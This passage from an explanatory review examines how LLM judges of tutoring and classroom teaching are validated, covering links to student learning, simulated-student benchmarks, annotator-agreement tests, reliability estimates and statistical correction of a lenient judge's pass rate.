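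The other numbers are the shares for task and transcript combined with the model (0.20), with the prompt (0.02), and with both plus noise (0.17). With one model and one prompt, the same formula gives only 0.24. So most of the error in a single score is specific to that score, but averaging over many models leaves mainly the error they share, which is consistent with Hardy and Kim's results from combining models.

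### Is value-added a fair test?

Experts' ratings of a short segment don't predict value-added well either. In Hardy and Kim's comparison, the tau between experts' ratings and value-added was 0.14 and 0.06 on the two CLASS tasks, and 0.11 and 0.03 on the two MQI tasks. Earlier research that averaged more ratings found Pearson correlations of 0.18 for CLASS and 0.09 for MQI. It is therefore unrealistic to expect a judge to reach a tau of 0.5, and one with a tau of 0.05 would do about as well as a trained observer.

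Hardy and Kim used seven tests for each task to check whether the weak link between expert ratings and student learning was real. One test, for example, was whether the highest-rated quarter of lessons had higher value-added than the lowest-rated quarter. Expert ratings passed all seven tests on three of the tasks, but only five on handling of errors, the task where weighting the models had such a bad effect. Because the link between expert ratings and learning is weakest on that task, the claim that models do worse than experts is least secure there.

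Noise in value-added can't easily explain the negative results. Random noise pulls a correlation towards zero, but it doesn't turn a positive relationship into a consistently negative one. The experts' ratings were compared with the same noisy measure and were positively related to it on all four tasks.

Confounding is a more serious problem, because value-added measures a teacher's whole year and a model's rating covers one short segment. The segments that models rated highly may have come more often from certain districts or from untypical lessons. Hardy and Kim tried to account for this by adjusting value-added for the district, grade, class size, students' earlier scores and several other factors, including how typical each segment was of the teacher. The average alignment across models was still negative on all seven tasks, from −0.12 for students' reasoning to −0.36 for behaviour management.

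These adjustments help, but they also create problems. For example, they account for the teacher's knowledge of maths and common misconceptions. If more knowledgeable teachers teach better, and a judge rates their teaching higher, adjusting for knowledge discounts some of what the judge got right.

The −0.36 is also surprisingly strong. Taken at face value, it suggests that reversing the models' behaviour scores would predict learning better than a trained observer's rating does. This may be true, but it could also mean that something about these classes affects both the transcripts and the test results. All 16 models scored the same lessons, so their agreement doesn't amount to 16 separate tests. Hardy and Kim acknowledge that the test set may contain confounding factors they couldn't observe.

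The models also had only transcripts, while the experts watched video. To check that the lessons could be rated from text alone, Hardy and Kim reran smaller language models that Hardy had trained to rate them. This is a sensible check, although those models had learned from expert ratings, unlike the 16 LLMs.

Finally, the models are getting old, and the newest ones the paper names are from 2025. Hardy and Kim doubt that greater capability will solve the problem. They blame pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, because real classroom talk is almost absent from the internet. That is plausible, but they didn't compare models with different pretraining. Neither their explanation nor the error analysis shows how well a newer model would judge teaching.

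The study is good evidence that a judge's agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that its scores are linked to how much students learn. It is weaker evidence that LLM judges give higher scores to worse teaching, because the negative results all come from one set of US maths lessons recorded more than a decade ago.

### Trained models with better results

More encouragingly, Hardy found in 2025 that his trained models' overall scores for teachers were positively related to value-added, which shows that transcripts contain some information about learning. Combining many scores for each teacher also makes the comparison with a whole year's results fairer than using the score from a single segment.

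*ConvoLearn* (2026) also combined scores in this way. It trained a small language model on tutoring conversations, used the model to score the NCTE lessons in chunks of 20 turns, and averaged the scores for each teacher and year. Across 322 of these averages, the scores had small positive correlations with five of six MQI measures and two of five CLASS measures. The significant correlations with the CLASS measures of feedback quality and applied problem solving were only about 0.13. The MQI and CLASS scores are expert ratings, so these results don't show whether the model recognises teaching that helps students learn.

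### Simulated students who sit a test

Measuring how much real students learn is slow and expensive, so some researchers test AI tutors on simulated students. *EducationQ* (Shi, Liang and Xu, 2025) tested 14 models, mostly from 2024, as tutors to a student played by Llama 3.1 70B. The student first answered 1,498 difficult multiple-choice questions and got 47.7% right. It then had a five-round conversation with the tutor about each question and answered the question again.

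The most effective tutor was Llama 3.1 70B, which raised the accuracy of the student, a copy of the same model, by 11.0 percentage points. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B raised it by 6.1 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 3.8. Sharing a model with the student doesn't fully explain Llama 70B's lead, because in a smaller test it also beat the two other tutors tried when the student was a Qwen or Mistral model.

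The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge the conversations on 17 aspects of teaching. To check its judgments, they took 50 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the student improved after one conversation but not after the other. Seven educators and one of the paper's authors chose the better conversation in each pair, and their majority choice matched GPT-4o's in 39 pairs, or 78%. Guessing would match in about half. With only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 87%.

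The human reviewers gave the successful conversations an average of 7.4 out of 10 and the unsuccessful ones 6.4. A statistical model using GPT-4o's scores distinguished the two kinds about 77% of the time. Here, at least, the judge's scores and the human reviewers' scores were both consistent with the measured outcome.

However, the outcome was not much like human learning. The student answered the same question again with the conversation still in front of it, so it didn't have to remember what it had been taught or apply it to a new problem. The tutor couldn't see the answer options, but it could see whether the student's first answer was wrong, so it could produce a "gain" just by casting doubt on a wrong answer.

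Some of the gains were probably also luck. After conversations with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the student changed 188 wrong answers to right ones, but also 75 right answers to wrong ones. The paired conversations came from questions on which only one tutor had succeeded, and a chance change of answer could easily look like such a success. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated student doesn't represent differences in age, background or motivation.

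*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) dealt with one of these problems by hiding the test question from the tutor. The tutor could teach only the relevant topics from the syllabus for China's university entrance exam. In maths, the best tutor, Qwen3-235B, raised the accuracy of a small Qwen student by 7.6 percentage points. But listing the topics for the student, without any teaching, raised it by 4.4 points. Much of the apparent learning in a simulated student may therefore come from reminding the model of things it already knew.

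### What students did with the feedback

Data from real students can show whether they used a tutor's advice, even without a test of what they learned. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at Berkeley. When a submission failed a test, an AI tutor gave the student feedback. The tutor used GPT-4 in both years of the study, but in autumn 2025 it was also prompted to look for likely misconceptions from a list the instructors had written.

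GPT-4.1 (2025) judged the feedback on Maurya and colleagues' eight dimensions. It also compared each submission with the student's next one to decide which sentences of feedback the student had acted on, and whether correctly. On 20 interactions, its agreement (kappa) with two people was 0.65 and 0.44 for teaching quality, and 0.67 to 0.76 for whether students used the feedback.

The two tutors had similar teaching scores. The newer one avoided revealing the answer in 99.7% of messages, compared with 94.0% for the older one, and was clear about the next step in 88.0%, compared with 89.2%. Students' behaviour differed much more. Depending on the assignment, the share of feedback sentences that students acted on was 9 to 21 percentage points higher with the newer tutor. The share of the resulting changes that were correct was also higher on the first assignment, at 56% compared with 26%, but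 lower on the fourth, at 56% compared with 60%.

Niousha and colleagues also found that students' ratings of helpfulness were more closely related to whether they had used the feedback than to its teaching scores. This doesn't show that the teaching scores were wrong, because nearly all the messages had good scores, which left little variation to relate to the ratings. The top rating was also worded "helpful, all fixed", so part of the relationship with successful use was built into the scale.

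The two tutors served different students in different years, so other changes could explain part of the difference in behaviour. Students can also act on feedback without learning from it. A student who copies a corrected line has used the feedback successfully, but may not be able to write that line in an exam.

### Few studies reach real learning

Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on LLM tutors and ranked them by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Of these papers, 87.5% assessed teaching quality, but only 38.6% reported any later outcome for the learner or the task.

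| Level of evidence | Papers that reached at least this level |
|---|---|
| A part of the tutor, or a single reply, works as intended | 88 |
| The teaching is of good quality | 76 |
| The tutor affects the task or the conversation | 27 |
| Real students learn | 10 |
| Real students remember it later or apply it to new problems | 1 |

A paper about detecting misconceptions, for instance, may not need to measure learning, so these figures aren't failure rates. But even among the 62 papers whose tutors followed an explicit teaching strategy, only 10 measured what real students learned.

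The results from real students are mixed. Adak and colleagues conclude that LLM tutors can improve learning if the help is well structured and students engage with it. In a five-month trial in high schools, students whose practice problems adapted to them did better in a final exam taken without AI than students who followed a fixed sequence. But another tutor, Ruffle&Riley, had no significant short-term learning advantage over reading, although it made students more engaged and a judge that scored engagement would therefore have rated it higher.

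No published study seems to have compared an LLM judge's scores for AI tutors with how much real students learned from them. The closest evidence is Bastani and colleagues' experiment, in which a tutor that gave hints did much less harm than one that gave answers. A judge that marked tutors down for revealing answers would have ranked those two correctly, but that is a single comparison between two very different tutors. The experiments that measured learning also produced tutoring conversations, so researchers could have a judge score them and check whether students in the higher-rated conversations learned more.

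## How should a judge be checked before its scores are used?

A judge's published agreement with people is a poor guide to how well it will work in other settings. The judges of forum answers became much less accurate when different models wrote the answers. Users should therefore test a judge on the kind of teaching it will score.

### The steps in order

Suppose a school district wants an LLM judge to check whether an AI maths tutor gives students useful guidance.

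1. State the decision the scores will serve. Choosing between two tutors requires a judge that is equally lenient towards both, while finding bad replies requires one that misses few of them. The district should also decide now what result would be good enough, because a mediocre figure is easy to excuse afterwards.
2. Define the dimensions, with rules for doubtful cases. Otherwise a disagreement may only mean that the judge and the teachers were scoring different things. For recorded lessons, the rules should also fix the time segments. Thomas and colleagues describe labels for classroom videos with raw agreement often above 90% but low kappa, which the researchers blamed on small differences in timing.
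3. Choose raters with the relevant expertise. A judge that matches computer scientists may not match maths teachers. The district should record the raters' experience and how they settle disagreements. Thomas and colleagues warn that raters who discuss their scores until kappa reaches a target may be forcing agreement on cases that reasonable teachers read differently.
4. Measure the human baseline. Raters should work alone and without seeing the judge's scores. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper admits pulls people towards it. If the teachers barely agree with each other, the rubric needs work before anyone tests a judge.
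5. Tune the prompt on one sample and test it on another, to avoid overfitting. All the replies to one dialogue should go in the same sample. Otherwise the prompt may already contain advice about the mistakes in the test.
6. Report each dimension separately, so that a strong result for tone can't hide a weak one for guidance. The report should include missing and invalid scores. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 8% of Qwen3.8-27B's scores weren't on the scale it had been told to use.
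7. Test other tutors, subjects and formats, including some obviously defective replies. In the same study, some replies ran on into repeated or unrelated text until they hit a length limit. Four judges gave these much lower scores for relevance, but Granite-4.2-30B scored them almost the same as normal replies (0.98 and 0.99 out of 1).
8. Re-check when the judge model changes, because a new version may be stricter or make different mistakes. This is cheap if the district has kept the test replies and the teachers' scores.

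### Is the judge as good as another teacher?

The judge needs to be compared fairly with the human baseline in step 4. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) compare the judge with one human rater at a time, measuring how well each of the two matches the remaining raters.

Suppose three teachers label a reply "Yes", "Yes" and "To some extent", and the judge labels it "Yes". If we leave out the third teacher, the judge matches both remaining teachers and the third teacher matches neither, so the judge wins. If we leave out the first teacher instead, the judge and the first teacher each match one of the other two, so they tie, which counts as a win for both.

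Let a be the share of replies on which the judge does at least as well as the teacher left out, and b the share on which that teacher does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the teacher if a statistical test shows that

a > b − ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, and suggest requiring more than half in high-stakes work. To compare judges with each other, they use the average of a over all the raters, called the average advantage probability.

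Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a study of whether a two-hour workshop helped students aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school use a chatbot for science problems. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored the 116 students' final answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and rated the quality of the chatbot's answers.

The researchers first set criteria for Krippendorff's alpha and for this test, and people independently rated a random sample of about 10% of the material. GPT-4o scored the rest only after it had met the criteria. This is a good order, but marking a science answer is easier than judging guidance, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o could judge guidance. The main text also doesn't describe the raters' expertise.

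A judge can pass the test even if the teacher is better more often. With ε at 0.2 and enough replies, a judge could pass with a = 0.75 and b = 0.90, which means the teacher is better on 25% of replies and the judge on only 10%.

Noisy raters also make the test easier to pass. Suppose three raters label replies at random, choosing "Yes" 78% of the time and each of two other labels 11% of the time. Any two of them would agree on 63% of replies, while a judge that always answers "Yes" would agree with each of them on 78% and pass. Calderon and colleagues propose an adjustment for uneven label frequencies, but no adjustment can make random ratings informative.

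*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a successor for projects in which different people rate different items. This suits lesson observation, where few observers have time to watch every recording. The test repeatedly draws a few human scores for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. By default, with three scores per item, disagreement may rise by a tenth. For example, if the human scores have an alpha of 0.60, the test has to show that alpha stays above 0.56 with the judge included.

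Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets, none of which they describe as about teaching quality. The judges passed the test in 35.3% of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 47.3% when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise against using it if human agreement is below 0.2, because people then share too little opinion for a judge to preserve.

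### Easy cases and disputed ones

A judge can also look better than people because of how researchers treat disputed items. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, studied this with three software tasks: summarising code, describing changes to code, and rating how readable code is. They grouped the items by how closely the human raters agreed. Within each group, they compared the judge's score with the median human score, and each person's score with the median of the other people's scores. They call the second comparison the matched baseline.

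The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for ratings of how well 400 messages explained the reason for a code change. Six people and the judge, GPT-4, rated the messages.

| How far people agreed | Share of messages | People with each other | Matched baseline | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Same score from everyone | 21% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Within one point | 29% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
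| Two or more points apart | 50% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

GPT-4's 0.75 is higher than the human figure of 0.69 but slightly below the matched baseline. On the disputed messages, using the matched baseline reduces GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to 0.06, which is not statistically significant.

The remaining lead could come from how the researchers chose the disputed items. People agree little on these items by definition, but nothing similar limits the judge. To check this, He, Shan and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on disputed code summaries. That person appeared to beat the other raters by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead in the same comparison was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

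Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the matched baseline on every task, though the gap for readability could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges. But they used the older judges' prompts unchanged, so prompts written for them might have closed some of the gap.

The same method would work for tutors' replies. It is best to start with the replies where all the teachers agree and the judge disagrees with them, because these are the judge's clearest mistakes. Exact agreement may be more useful than alpha here. When nearly all the scores in a group are the same, a few errors can make alpha very low, which partly explains GPT-4's alpha of 0.58.

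### How many answers does it take to score a person?

Even a judge that scores each answer well may have too few answers to assess the person who wrote them. Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning-Aware Reliability Estimation for Tutor Skill Assessment Using Large Language Models*, with 985 college students training as tutors. The trainees took up to 12 short online lessons on topics such as reacting to errors and giving praise. Before and after the instruction, they wrote how they would respond to a student and why, and answered multiple-choice questions on the same points. GPT-4-turbo scored the written answers.

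A common way to estimate a test's reliability is to split it in half and see whether the same people do well on both halves. But these trainees improved during each lesson, and most completed only a few lessons. The researchers therefore used a version of the Rasch model, which estimates a person's skill from which questions they answer correctly and how hard those questions are:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b + skill + ease + time

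P is the chance that a trainee answers a question correctly, and b sets the overall level. The other terms are the trainee's skill, the ease of the question, and the effect of answering before or after the instruction. The researchers fitted the model separately to two random halves of the questions, correlated the two sets of skill estimates, and adjusted the result upwards because each half is shorter than the full test. They repeated this for 1,000 random splits and averaged the results.

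Reliability was 0.733 for written answers, 0.652 for multiple choice and 0.774 for both together. Reliability within a single lesson averaged only 0.60. Borchers and colleagues conclude that about 14 written answers are enough for the usual threshold of 0.7. Reaching 0.9 would take about 46 written answers, by the standard formula for longer tests.

This kind of reliability differs from both repeatability and agreement, and a biased judge can raise it. If GPT-4-turbo favoured fluent writers, for example, the same people would score well on both halves. Earlier comparisons with human scores give some reassurance, with F1 between 0.71 and 0.85 depending on the lesson. The researchers didn't test whether high-scoring trainees become better tutors. They also believe several versions of GPT-4-turbo scored the data over the years, but didn't test whether this mattered.

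### Correcting a lenient judge's pass rate

If a judge's errors are predictable, researchers can correct its average results. Suppose the district asks teachers to score 200 replies for useful guidance and runs the judge on the same replies. The teachers' agreed labels count as the correct answers. The judge gives too much credit for questions, so it passes many replies that the teachers fail.

| Teachers' label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
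|---|---|---|---|
| Useful guidance | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| No useful guidance | 24 | 56 | 80 |

The judge assesses 85% of the replies correctly, with a kappa of 0.68, which many papers would call good. Its true-positive rate, t, is 114/120 = 0.95, and its false-positive rate, f, is 24/80 = 0.30.

The district then has the judge score 1,000 replies from a new version of the tutor, and it passes 70% of them. If the real pass rate is θ, the judge's pass rate p should be

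p = tθ + f(1 − θ)

The first term is the good replies that the judge passes, and the second is the bad ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both rearrange this relationship to find the real rate:

θ = (p − f) / (t − f) = (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.62

With these error rates, a tutor that gives useful guidance 30% of the time would appear to do so 50% of the time, while one at 90% would appear to be at 89%. Subtracting a fixed amount from every tutor's pass rate therefore wouldn't correct the results.

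The corrected figure is also less certain than the original. Its standard error is roughly

√(v(p) + θ²v(t) + (1 − θ)²v(f)) / (t − f)

where each v is the variance of that estimate, x(1 − x)/n for a rate x measured on n replies. Here the standard error is 0.042, so the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 70%. The interval for the uncorrected rate would be only 67% to 73%, but it would be centred on the wrong number.

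Adding human labels reduces the margin of error more than adding judge scores does. Doubling the number of human labels would reduce it from about 8 points to between 6 and 7, while even an unlimited number of judge scores would reduce it only to 7.

If t and f are close together, the judge can barely tell good replies from bad, and dividing by their small difference magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. Having too few examples of one label can also make the correction fail. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one set of film recommendations had only three negative labels, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

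The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the new tutor, and the interval doesn't account for the risk that they differ. If the new version asks more empty questions, the judge's false-positive rate might be 0.45. The real pass rate would then be 50%, outside the interval. The teachers passed 60% of the original 200 replies and the judge passed 69%, so the judge would score the new tutor slightly higher than the old one even though its real pass rate was 10 percentage points lower.

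Published corrections have the same problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of comments from peer reviews, then applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs written by two humans, and the paper calls the assumption that the rates carry over "plausible but untested". The researchers calculated their intervals by resampling whole papers, which allows for similarities between comments on the same paper. The district should also resample whole dialogues if several of its replies answer the same student.

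Labeling more of the old tutor's replies wouldn't remove this risk, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes the same limit in its own correction. The district needs teachers to label some replies from the new version.

The correction also applies only to the overall rate. About 115 of the 700 replies the judge passed would still be bad, and the formula can't identify them.

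### Checking one model with another

Checking a judge's scores with another model avoids the expense of expert labels, but the two models may agree closely only because they make the same mistakes. Thomas and colleagues call this kind of check circular validation and warn that it can amplify biases that the models share.

Circularity can be harder to notice when a model writes the rubric, the reference answers or the training examples. Thomas and colleagues also suggest checking whether a person can predict a judge's score from its explanation. This check can catch explanations that don't fit the scores, but not a judge that consistently applies a bad idea of teaching.

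In October 2026, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* tested how much researchers can check about a judge before experts label anything. DeShong and colleagues had five models judge 1,200 replies from AI coaches for dental hygiene students. They first defined what to measure, then looked for unusable scores and compared three smaller judges with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They also tested for bias towards related models and checked whether the choice of coach depended on the judge. They have not yet carried out the planned sixth stage, a comparison with experts.

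Two of the smaller judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, passed the comparison on six of seven qualities. A smaller judge passed unless the data showed that it agreed with Claude and GPT less than they agreed with each other. This standard was low, because the rank correlation between Claude and GPT was only 0.34 to 0.58. With fewer replies, a poor judge would be more likely to pass, because the results would be less certain.

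GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 replies for invented facts when no other judge did. These may be real errors or false alarms, and only experts can settle which. Claude Sonnet 5 also wrote all the scenarios and reference answers, and no expert checked them.

This sort of screening helps reject broken judges and decide which replies experts should read first. The experts should also read a random sample of the replies on which all the judges agree, because any mistakes the judges share would be there.

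### How much evidence is enough?

Thomas and colleagues argue that how much agreement a project needs depends on what people will do with the labels. Ranking AI tutors requires the least, because errors on single replies are tolerable if they average out and affect every tutor equally. The district should have teachers label a sample of replies from each tutor, including the newest, and compare the judge's error rates across tutors. It should treat small differences in scores as ties, such as a two-point lead when each tutor's score has a margin of error of eight points.

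A judge that gives feedback to teachers needs good agreement on single lessons, for each dimension the feedback covers. It needn't be perfect, because a teacher can ignore a bad comment, but the teacher should be able to see the passage behind each comment. The judge could also comment only on clear cases. Thomas and colleagues note that even when raters seldom agree on a quality, the examples they do agree on can be useful for training teachers. The best evidence would be a trial of whether the feedback improves learning. Researchers tested Tutor CoPilot, an AI system that advises tutors, this way, comparing students whose tutors did and didn't have its advice.

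Decisions about a teacher's job need much stronger evidence. The judge would have to match trained observers on each dimension across subjects and groups of students, particularly for weak lessons. Each teacher would need scores from many lessons, and higher scores would have to go with more student learning. No published study seems to have shown all this for any LLM judge, and in Hardy and Kim's study the models' scores were negatively related to learning. Districts shouldn't use a judge's scores in these decisions at present. If a district is worried about a teacher, it should send a trained observer who hasn't seen the judge's scores.
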